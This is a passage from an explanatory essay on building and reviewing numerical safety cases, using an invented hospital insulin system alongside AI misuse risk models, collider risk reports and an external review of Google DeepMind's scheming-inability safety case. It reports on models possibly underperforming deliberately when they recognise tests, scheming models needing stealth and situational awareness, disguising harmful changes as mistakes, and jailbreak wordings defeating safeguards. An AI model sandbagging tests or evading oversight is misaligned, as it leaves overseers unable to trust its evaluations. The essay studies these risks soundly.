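Anterola and colleagues wrote out the same chain for biological attacks, measuring harm in casualties, but declined to put numbers in it. They say the rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era is effectively zero, so nobody has observed any of the three quantities. A wrong estimate for cybercrime will eventually conflict with incident reports, but there are no comparable data to expose a wrong estimate for biological attacks.

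The lack of attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the rule of three, even thirty years without an attack would show only that the annual probability is below about 1 in 10, at 95% confidence. That bound would also describe a period when attackers had no help from capable AI.

Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. On some knowledge tests, models already score close to the maximum, so the tests can't distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Other tests cover only part of the process. Anthropic's trials with human participants, which come closest to covering all of it, found a 1.82-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.97-fold improvement with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small, Anthropic reported them without confidence intervals, and outsiders can't repeat them. Anterola and colleagues add that a model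 might have withheld help if it recognised the trial.

The structure of the chain is also uncertain. Multiplying the chances of completing each stage gives a low overall probability if one stage is very hard. But if attackers can complete that stage in several ways and the model includes only one, the result will be too low. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future threshold would need, including estimates from an expert panel for the hardest stages.

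### Asking experts properly

An expert's casual guess is poor evidence, so analysts use structured expert elicitation, in which they ask precise questions, request a range as well as a best guess, and record the experts' reasons. In the Delphi method, experts first answer separately, then read one another's answers and reasons without names attached and revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for the most senior person to decide the group's answer.

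*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. Participants said that few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well enough to give useful estimates. Skilled general forecasters do well on some questions, but nobody knows whether they can judge how far an AI model helps with one technical step of an attack.

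In the insulin example, the hospitals can't test the bound of 0.02 deaths per dangerous dose that a nurse misses, so they use elicitation. They describe typical wrong doses on their own wards to eight diabetes specialists. Each specialist gives a value that they are 98.33% sure the true average doesn't exceed, and the answers range from 0.008 to 0.02. The hospitals use the highest answer, because averaging them could hide the answer of the one specialist who has thought of a danger that the others overlooked.

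The hospitals can check the specialists by asking them about past cases with known outcomes. To show with 95% confidence that a specialist's upper values are too low at most 1.67% of the time, the hospitals would need the specialist to answer about 180 questions without giving an upper value that was too low. Few doctors would answer that many questions, so the hospitals would still have to take the 98.33% figure partly on trust.

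It is also a degree of belief, so the hospitals have to restate their statistical confidence in the other two bounds as degrees of belief. This hardly changes the figures if they start by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, but they then have to defend that assumption.

A cheaper option is to use language models in place of human experts. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, tried this in 2025 alongside human experts. Jackson and colleagues consider it promising, partly because some studies found that the models' risk estimates correlate closely with those of human experts. But estimates that were always a tenth of the experts' would correlate perfectly with them and still be far too low. Using AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are is also circular, especially if future models can detect how their estimates will be used.

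In a companion study, SaferAI applied its method to nine kinds of cyberattack. According to Anterola and colleagues, human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine.

### Simulating the whole chain

Murray and colleagues' method has six steps: choose scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators such as test scores, estimate how AI changes the risk, and combine the results. For the last step, they turn experts' answers about each probability into a curve showing how likely each value is. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks a random value from each curve, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The 95th percentile is the level of harm that 95% of the runs do not exceed.

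Suppose a panel gives these invented answers:

| Quantity | Middle estimate | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Multiplying the three middle estimates gives 2 expected deaths a year. If the three quantities are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of the product is about 32. Multiplying the three high values gives 180, which is much higher because independent quantities are rarely all high at once.

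But a panel that underestimates attackers may underestimate both how many will try and how many will succeed. If all three errors rise and fall together, the 95th percentile is 180. Whether it is 32 or 180 depends on how the errors are related, which can't be determined from the experts' three separate answers.

Jackson and colleagues write that most current AI risk models assume independence and that the assumption is "rarely justified", since an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Estimating the dependencies is laborious, because five quantities have 10 pairs that might be connected and ten have 45.

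One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which, with probabilities attached. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes this for cyber risk and illustrates it with phishing. Analysts can update the network as new evidence arrives, and they don't have to assume that its parts are independent. But a yes-or-no outcome with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and experts may have evidence for only a few.

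Even with the connections right, the 95th percentile is an upper bound only if the rest of the model is right too. Increasing the number of runs from ten thousand to ten million would estimate the 32 more precisely but add no evidence about attackers. A route to harm that the model omits contributes nothing in any run, so it can't raise the 95th percentile. Workshop participants warned that, for this reason, many current models may in effect give lower bounds on risk. The models also usually describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

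Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures and comparing them. Disagreement between the models shows which assumptions matter. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the estimates can all be too low if the same panel supplied the numbers for every model or if every model omits the same route to harm.

### Are these numbers disguised guesses?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that some probabilities are worse than none. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

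- **Past cases.** Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing in history resembles human extinction caused by AI.
- **Theory.** Physics and records of small impacts allow scientists to estimate the risk from large asteroids. No comparable theory covers AI and the people who govern it.
- **Judgement.** Without past cases or theory, forecasters can only offer their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

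Participants in a 2022 tournament spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among expert forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters put it close to zero.

Track records don't show who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare danger, and no one could tell from the scores.

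When Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026, they wrote that making quantitative forecasts is generally good and that the problem is specific to existential risk from AI. The original essay also accepts forecasts of AI milestones, because milestones occur often enough for people to check who predicted them well.

The argument still applies to parts of narrower models. The cybercrime baseline passes their first test because it rests on surveys of victims. The factors for different forms of release do not, since Anterola and colleagues cite no evidence for them. In the misuse safety case, the developer measures how long the safeguards delay testers but may have only judgement to estimate the number of attempts. The objection applies almost in full to biological attacks. If the estimated number of attempts could be wrong by a factor of 100, so could the expected harm, however carefully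 the developer has tested its safeguards.

Modellers reply that decisions can't wait for better data. Jackson and colleagues concede that nobody can show a model to be valid if it has never been checked against outcomes. But the outcomes here are catastrophes, which the models are supposed to help prevent. They think a risk model only has to help people decide sensibly under uncertainty, not predict the future perfectly. They also value building one because it forces people to state their assumptions and exposes gaps in the evidence. Clymer and colleagues also believe that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

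This reply is convincing when the model is used to compare options. In the invented misuse example, the safeguards cut the added risk from 25.9 expected deaths a year to 1.3, a reduction of 95%. The reduction would be the same with 2,000 attempts a year instead of 20, because both figures scale with the number of attempts. A developer could therefore use the model to choose between safeguards while knowing very little about how many attempts to expect. But with 2,000 attempts, the added risk would be 130 deaths a year, so a developer with that little knowledge could not use the model to claim that the added risk is at most 1.3.

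Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want governments to restrict AI, so a restriction loses its support if those people can't justify their probabilities. In a safety case, the developer has the burden of proof, so a failure to justify the probabilities counts against release. A developer whose experts disagree by a factor of 100 can't use the middle of their range as a bound. It can use the top of the range if it has grounds to think the true value is no higher, find better evidence, or admit that it has no numerical bound.

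## Allowing for errors in the safety case itself

The hospitals' bound of 0.02 expected deaths a year from wrong doses is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound. The tests might have missed a type of patient, someone might have copied a figure wrongly, or all eight diabetes specialists might have learned the same mistake. The 0.02 doesn't account for these possibilities. This matters little when a bound is loose, but it matters more when the claimed risk is very low, because the argument may be much more likely to be wrong than the accident is to happen.

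### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Strictly, this is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The argument must be either sound or flawed, so the total probability is the sum of two products:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

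Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening:

- Sound: 0.999 × 1 in a billion = about 1 in a billion
- Flawed: 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000 = 1 in a million
- Total: just over 1 in a million

The total is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the report had claimed that the catastrophe was impossible, the total would still be 1 in a million.

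A flawed argument could also have overstated the risk, but Ord and colleagues reply that almost any other value is higher than 1 in a billion. They also address the objection that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the risks cancel out. This answer doesn't help when someone has described a mechanism, as physicists have for particle colliders.

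The formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the report's figure of 1 in a billion is correct. The remaining 10% chance that they are right still raises the probability to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The evidence on how often arguments are flawed is rough. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though they know a life may depend on it. People who write safety reports probably have more time to check their arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more reliable.

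A flaw can be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in the calculation:

- Theory: Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
- Model: The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the nuclear physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman.
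- Calculation: NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. The misprinted formula in Clymer and colleagues' misuse safety case is the same sort of slip.

### The collider reports

Around 2000, two groups of physicists examined whether a new collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, could destroy the Earth. The main worry was strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. Both groups argued from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in nature. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, they should have destroyed the Moon or made stars explode more often than astronomers observe. From the observed rate of exploding stars, Dar and colleagues calculated that the probability of a rapid catastrophe was below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's planned ten years.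 Kent pointed out that, with 6 billion people alive, this bound allows up to 120 expected deaths.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed, but suppose it were 1 in 10,000:

- Sound: 0.997 × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 2 × 10⁻⁸
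- Flawed: 0.003 × 1 in 10,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁷
- Total: 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, or 16 times the published bound

This total would allow about 1,900 expected deaths instead of 120.

In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the cosmic ray argument relied too much on the Earth's survival. People can live only on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving planet even in a universe where such disasters destroy most planets. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and arrived at a bound of less than 1 in a trillion a year, which is lower than Dar's. The episode showed that experts could miss a flaw for years in an argument about the end of the world, although the flaw didn't mean that the collider was dangerous.

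The physicists also misinterpreted their own figures. Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Their bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸ for a ten-year run, and 500 million years is 50 million such runs. Since 50 million × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 1, the bound would not rule out the near-certain destruction of the Earth during that time. The other group, Busza and colleagues, had bounds as weak as about 1 in 10,000 and described them as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew this assurance after Kent criticised it. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to have the collider authorised again on the basis of the revised report.

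The assumed 1 in 10,000 may be far too high, because physicists also had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist, and those reasons would remain if the cosmic ray argument failed. The 2 × 10⁻⁸ figure doesn't provide that reassurance, because it applies only if the cosmic ray argument is sound.

### Assuming the worst

When nobody can say how likely failure is if the argument is wrong, a writer can assume that it is certain. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derive a formula for this. An assessor believes that a system's probability of failure is at most b, but has a doubt of x, meaning a probability of x that this is false. The most pessimistic belief that fits is that the system fails with probability exactly b if the argument is right and fails every time if it is wrong. The probability that the system fails when next needed is then:

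x + (1 − x)b

At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the software meant to shut down the reactor in an emergency originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, according to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). Experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. The assessors reviewed the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because they could rely more on a simpler hardware backup. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

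By the worst-case formula, "reasonably confident" isn't enough:

- Requirement: x + (1 − x) × 0.0001 ≤ 0.001
- Largest doubt allowed: x = about 0.0009

To show that the probability of failure is no more than 1 in 1,000, the assessors would have to be 99.91% confident in the software's bound of 1 in 10,000. At 99% confidence, the worst-case probability of failure is about 1 in 100, ten times too high. A bound of 1 in a billion would hardly help, since it would raise the permitted doubt only from 0.09% to 0.1%. Later tests of the Sizewell software did support a bound of 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

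A doubt as low as 0.0009 is very hard to justify. By the rule of three, an assessor relying on past experience would need a record of about 3,300 similar safety cases, none of which turned out to be seriously flawed.

The requirement becomes much easier to meet if something limits the damage when the main argument is wrong. Suppose a simple backup ensures that the system fails at most 1 time in 100 even then:

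- Requirement: x × 0.01 + (1 − x) × 0.0001 ≤ 0.001
- Largest doubt allowed: x = about 0.09

A record of about 33 sound safety cases would now be enough. The backup therefore allows a hundred times as much doubt about the main argument, although it is only moderately reliable. But the evidence for the backup's 1 in 100 chance of failure must not depend on the main argument, or the same mistake could invalidate both.

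Doubt matters even when nobody assumes certain failure. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system for a nuclear plant. Three had serious doubts about it. The other nine were about 90% confident that it failed on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, as SIL 2 requires. But their answers implied an average failure probability of about 1 in 100, the SIL 2 limit, because the small chance that the system was much worse raised the average.

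### A 2% doubt about the insulin tests

The hospitals tested the insulin software on 41,000 doses, but suppose that most of the tests used stored patient records. Staff may have corrected a wrong weight or a missing blood test before anyone filed the record. On the wards, the software has to work from the uncorrected version. The hospitals put the chance that the tests don't represent the wards at 2%. If they don't, dangerous proposals could be 100 times as frequent, which would mean 2,000 a year instead of 20, with nurses missing 100 of them:

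- Tests represent the wards: 98% × 0.02 deaths = 0.0196
- Tests don't represent the wards: 2% × 2 deaths = 0.04
- Total: about 0.06 expected deaths a year

The total exceeds the limit of 0.05 before the hospitals have counted any other scenario. Two thirds of the total comes from a possibility they consider very unlikely.

The hospitals already allow a 5% chance that their bound is too low, but bad luck in the tests and misjudgement by the specialists account for all of it. They could add the 2% and claim 93% confidence instead of 95%. This would be honest, but readers wouldn't learn how far too low the bound might be. Bad luck rarely hides a large error, since software with twice the permitted rate of dangerous proposals would have only about a 1 in 3,600 chance of passing all 41,000 tests. But unrepresentative tests could hide an error rate 100 times the bound, however many the hospitals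 ran.

The hospitals can easily check this doubt. They let the software propose 600 doses in the background, using records as they stand on randomly chosen wards at random times. If 1 in 100 proposals were dangerous, the chance of seeing no dangerous ones in 600 would be only 0.24%. If the hospitals see none, Bayesian updating reduces their doubt from 2% to about 0.005%, and the total falls back to about 0.02 expected deaths a year.

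These 600 tests would probably miss a fivefold increase in errors. But a 2% chance of a fivefold increase would add less than 0.002 expected deaths a year, compared with about 0.04 for a hundredfold increase. The hospitals would still need to fit this added risk within the limit, since the wrong-dose scenario has already used its whole share.

### Defeaters and separate arguments

The uncorrected records are an example of a defeater, a specific reason why a claim might be false or unsupported. This defeater led directly to a test, while a general worry that "the tests might be wrong" would have given the hospitals nothing specific to check.

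Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases, includes a search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. They check the logic, assess probabilities, challenge the argument with objections, and examine the risks that remain. The method also tests how strongly evidence supports a claim by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, a certificate from an inspector who passes every lift doesn't support the claim that a lift is safe, because a dangerous lift would have one too.

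Engineers can't answer some defeaters, so they may add a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, compare this to having separate teams write versions of the same program. As with programs, shared mistakes weaken the protection. If 1 flaw in 10 affects both arguments, the chance that both are flawed rises to at least 1 in 1,000.

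Ord and colleagues praise a study of whether a later collider, the Large Hadron Collider, could create a dangerous black hole. Its argument has three layers:

1. Several physical theories predict that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If it didn't evaporate, it could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, and known physics suggests that it couldn't do both.
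3. If it did both, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or cosmic rays would have created similar black holes that destroyed dense stars which astronomers can still see.

Each layer assumes that the previous ones have failed. A mistake about evaporation therefore wouldn't by itself invalidate the conclusion.

### The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

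Outsiders can find defeaters that a safety case's writers have overlooked or stopped worrying about. British nuclear guidance requires people independent of the supplier to check a safety system's final software and its test programme. Frontier AI has no such requirement, but in 2026 a small team showed what such a review might involve.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. Its main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. Google DeepMind argued that, to cause such harm, a scheming model would need both stealth as good as the best humans' and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using and watching it. The company's tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities.

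In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined the safety case using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid adopting each other's views. They then checked the logic, drew up a model of the system, listed ways it could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases" arguing that the safety case was inadequate. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, unlike METR's reviewers, who worked from Anthropic's internal report.

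The review found several important terms undefined:

- "Severe harm" had no threshold. The reviewers had to choose their own, which was more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.
- The "AI model" might mean the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and monitoring.
- "Internal deployment" might mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
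- "Default oversight" came with no description of who checks the model's work or who can stop it.

The case also assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The stated support for this was "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. They offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes.

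The CrowdStrike example is strong because it shows that one accepted change can do enormous damage without any stealth. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so they count more against the broad claim about severe harm than against the narrower argument about scheming. But a scheming model could make the same kind of change and let people think it was a mistake.

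The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The tests mostly examined the model by itself. In real use, its instructions and stored memory could supply information it failed to work out in the tests. The reviewers also found no proof that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed.

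Google DeepMind had already named about half of the defeaters on the reviewers' list, such as the possibility that a model acts too fast for people to oversee it. The company still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

Some of the criticism may be too harsh, because the reviewers judged the case by the standard for approving a model, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for that or had published it as research. They praised the case's clear argument and said that its gaps reflected the state of the whole field. Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0, so the review isn't an independent test of that method.

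The recommendations for developers would make such reviews rely less on guesswork. Developers should say which decision the case supports, define the system and where people will use it, and explain how each test relates to the claim. They should set numerical risk targets, estimate any remaining risk, and identify the weakest parts of the argument. The reviewers also want developers to respond to objections over several rounds and give trusted outsiders access to confidential evidence. They advise reviewers to list the risks themselves before reading the developer's list.

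The review didn't estimate the probability that Google DeepMind's conclusion was wrong. The reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally but reported their judgements only in words, because any numbers would have been highly subjective. A list of defeaters therefore can't yet provide a value for x in the worst-case formula. But six part-time reviewers found basic terms undefined, so it would be unjustified to assume that x is below 0.0009.

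### Confirmation bias

People assigned to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for inviting this confirmation bias. The Nimrod Review, the British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, made the same criticism.

The bias can make a numerical bound far too low because it pushes every judgement in the same direction. Suppose the writer of the insulin safety case makes favourable but defensible choices about the software's error rate, the nurses' miss rate and the deaths per dose. If each bound is half what it should be, their product is an eighth of the correct value. The correct figure would then be 0.16 expected deaths a year, more than three times the limit, instead of 0.02.

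Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. They think AI developers risk producing such documents when they start the safety case only after building the system. By then, the developer has spent the money and wants to release the product. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would rather developers focus on collecting evidence than on arguing for a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, when engineers can still change the design.

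One proposal was to replace safety cases with "risk cases", which concentrate on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this. Assurance 2.0 keeps the safety case but requires its writers to argue against it too. They must record the defeaters they find, answer them, and justify accepting any doubts that remain.

Listing objections and answering them is a good reply to the charge that safety cases contain only favourable evidence. It is less convincing as a way to prevent bias, because writers can still choose weak objections or accept weak answers. Google DeepMind's researchers listed serious defeaters and kept their conclusion.

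Leveson's remedy is for reviewers to start by trying to show that the system is *unsafe*. Barrett and colleagues adopted this approach. They also recommend naming the company, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case, because criticism is easier to accept when it isn't personal. Reviewers who set out to find danger may exaggerate it, so Ord and colleagues suggest repeated exchanges between a team that assesses the risk and a team that argues the system is dangerous. For the insulin system, the hospitals could pay outside pharmacists for each serious flaw they find, and ask a doctor with no stake in the purchase to judge whether the supplier has answered it.

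## Keeping the bound valid after release

The hospitals' evidence comes from version 3.2 of the insulin software, one mix of patients, and the nurses on particular wards. The bound holds next year only if all of these stay close to what the hospitals tested. Engineers in older industries could often count on that. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a traditional safety argument largely settles until the next design change or certification cycle, whereas AI developers keep discovering what a system can do after training it.

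### Which evidence survives a change

Suppose the supplier releases version 3.3 with a new dosing model. The hospitals have to reopen the safety case and run the 41,000 tests again, as they would after a repair. They can reuse the patient records if the supplier didn't tune the new version on them. If the new version then proposes the same dose as the old one in 40,900 cases, the experts need to judge only the other 100. The hospitals also have to retest the nurses' miss rate, because the new errors may be harder to spot, and the specialists have to reconsider the 0.02 deaths per missed dose, because the errors may be larger. Evidence about the wards, such as how many doses they need and how many patients have kidney failure, still applies.

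If an update only rearranges the screen and the dosing code stays identical, the 41,000 tests still count, but nurses may miss more errors on the unfamiliar screen.

The hospitals may not know about a change. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which that company can update outside the system owner's control. If the insulin software used such a model, its doses could change while its version number stayed at 3.2. The hospitals would need a contract that keeps the model unchanged, and they would need to run a set of imaginary patients through the software every morning to check whether any dose has changed.

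When the mix of users or patients changes, the old tests may still hold for each group. Suppose they support a bound of 1 dangerous proposal in 2,000 for patients with kidney failure and 1 in 20,000 for everyone else. The hospitals then open a kidney ward, and the share of proposals for these patients rises from 5% to 20%:

- Before: 5% × 1 in 2,000 + 95% × 1 in 20,000 = about 0.7 in 10,000
- After: 20% × 1 in 2,000 + 80% × 1 in 20,000 = 1.4 in 10,000

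The software is as good as before, but the bound is now above the permitted 1 in 10,000.

Reweighting doesn't help when people use a system in a way that nobody tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures before restoring limited access. It concluded that tests should match real use in the length of tasks as well as their mix. A million five-minute tasks completed safely would be weak evidence that a day-long task is safe.

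Denney and Pai distinguish changes in a system's environment from "practical drift", in which the people running the system gradually relax its safeguards to get more done. Nothing bad happens, so the relaxed practice starts to look normal. They compare this to keeping up with traffic moving faster than the speed limit. Buying new blood sugar meters changes the environment. The tests of the software still apply to correct readings, but the hospitals have to find out how often the new meters are wrong. Practical drift occurs if nurses on a busy ward start confirming doses in batches, and the old miss rate then no longer applies.

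Attackers can make a bound out of date even if the developer changes nothing. If someone publishes a wording that gets past an AI model's safeguards, the developer's figures for how long the safeguards delay an attacker may be wrong the same day. Estimates of how much harm a successful attack would do may still hold, but the developer has to have testers attack again with the new method and ask its experts again how many people are likely to try. Two years without an incident can't replace this work, because attackers in those years didn't have the method.

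### Measurements, triggers and named people

The autonomous vehicle standard UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes them as a way to detect safeguards that are not working as designed. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. This excludes many things that companies like to measure. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of cornering smoothness, which matters to passengers but isn't in itself a measure of safety.

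To build a set of indicators, the writer of a safety case can work through four steps:

1. Record every assumption that the bound depends on.
2. For each one, choose a measurement that would change if the assumption failed.
3. Set the value that triggers action and the amount of use over which to count, since five errors in a week are worse than five in a year.
4. Name the person who will restrict or withdraw the system, and the person who can approve a restart.

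The hospitals in the insulin example might end up with this:

| Assumption | Measurement | Trigger | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 10,000 proposals is dangerous | Dangerous proposals that nurses or weekly audits find | 5 in a month | Chief pharmacist restricts the system and reopens the safety case |
| Same | Same | 10 in a month | Duty pharmacist switches it off |
| Nurses miss at most 1 dangerous proposal in 20 | Planted errors, intercepted before they reach a patient | 10 missed out of 100 | Chief nurse orders a second check of every dose |
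| At most 200,000 proposals a year | Running total | 180,000 | Medical director stops any expansion |
| The dosing model has not changed | Version number and daily test patients | Any change | Duty pharmacist switches it off until a review |

Software exactly at the bound would reach 5 dangerous proposals in about 1 month in 36. Software five times worse would do so in 92% of months. A trigger of 3 would catch smaller rises but produce more false alarms, and staff who get too many false alarms stop taking them seriously.

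The planted errors are there partly to check the first measurement. If nurses stop looking carefully, they report fewer dangerous proposals, so the log looks better even as the wards become more dangerous. The hospitals also have to choose the people in the last column before there is any trouble, because a manager who has just paid for the system will find it easy to explain away five errors. A duty pharmacist can safely switch the system off at 3 a.m. only if the staff still know how to work out doses by hand.

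The definition of a failure has to stay fixed as well. Denney and Pai's self-steering aircraft has a safeguard that should disengage the camera system when the aircraft strays too far from the centre line. In their invented figures, the safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, and they allow at most 2 failures in 10 operations. To clear the runway sooner, the operator then lets aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts. By the original definition, 4 of the next 10 operations are failures. If the operator had also relaxed the definition, it might have recorded fewer failures.

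With these results, Denney and Pai lower their estimate of how often the safeguard works from 75% to 71% and raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured from 5% to 6.7%. Together, the two revisions raise the estimated probability that an aircraft will run off the runway by 49%. No aircraft has done so, and the rating in the risk matrix is still "low", so someone watching only accidents and ratings would see no change. The calculation uses average values, so a safety case that claims an upper bound would have to update that bound separately.

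### When the log reaches 35

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) notes that in a purely verbal safety case, an indicator can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged. A numerical safety case can use the size of the breach. Suppose the hospitals find 35 dangerous proposals in their log for the year, against a bound of 20. Software exactly at the bound would produce that many in only about 1 year in 670, so bad luck is a poor explanation. If the other bounds still hold:

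- Wrong doses: 35 × 1 in 20 × 0.02 = 0.035 expected deaths a year
- All other scenarios, at their full shares: 0.03
- Total: 0.065, above the limit of 0.05

The risk is probably higher than this, because the log leaves out dangerous proposals that nobody noticed. The count of 35 could also be low by chance. At the 98.33% confidence that the hospitals require for each bound, that year's evidence alone is compatible with a true rate of up to 50 a year. At that rate, wrong doses alone would use up the whole limit, so the hospitals have to reopen the safety case.

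A count of 21 wouldn't show that the bound is false, because software exactly at the bound makes more than 20 dangerous proposals in 44% of years. But the hospitals have the burden of proof, and a year's log would support the bound by itself only if it contained 10 or fewer.

The hospitals can reopen the safety case without switching the system off. They assumed that manual dosing would cause 0.1 expected deaths a year, so returning to it could kill more people than a system at 0.065 expected deaths a year. They would do better to restrict the system first, for example by capping the dose it can propose or excluding the patients for whom it makes most of its errors. The table has a second trigger because at 10 dangerous proposals a month, wrong doses alone would cause 0.12 expected deaths a year, which is more than manual dosing.

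The hospitals also need to check when the 35 dangerous proposals occurred. The software could have produced about three every month, but 35 is also the expected total for eleven months at the bound and one month at ten times the bound. In that second case, the danger may already be over, and the hospitals should ask why it lasted a month.

### The time it takes to respond

A bound for the year has to include the harm done between the moment something goes wrong and the moment someone corrects it. Suppose the worst plausible fault makes dangerous proposals ten times as common, so that wrong doses cause deaths at a rate of 0.2 a year until the hospitals fix it. If there is one such fault in the year, the expected deaths from wrong doses are:

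| Time from fault to correction | During the fault | Rest of the year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| 10 days | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 1 day | 0.0005 | 0.020 | 0.0205 |

The wrong-dose scenario has a share of only 0.02. If correction takes a month, the hospitals must either find another 0.015 within the limit or lower the normal rate enough to leave room for a month at the higher rate. They could count less than the full amount if they had evidence that such faults are rare, for example that they occur at most once in ten years.

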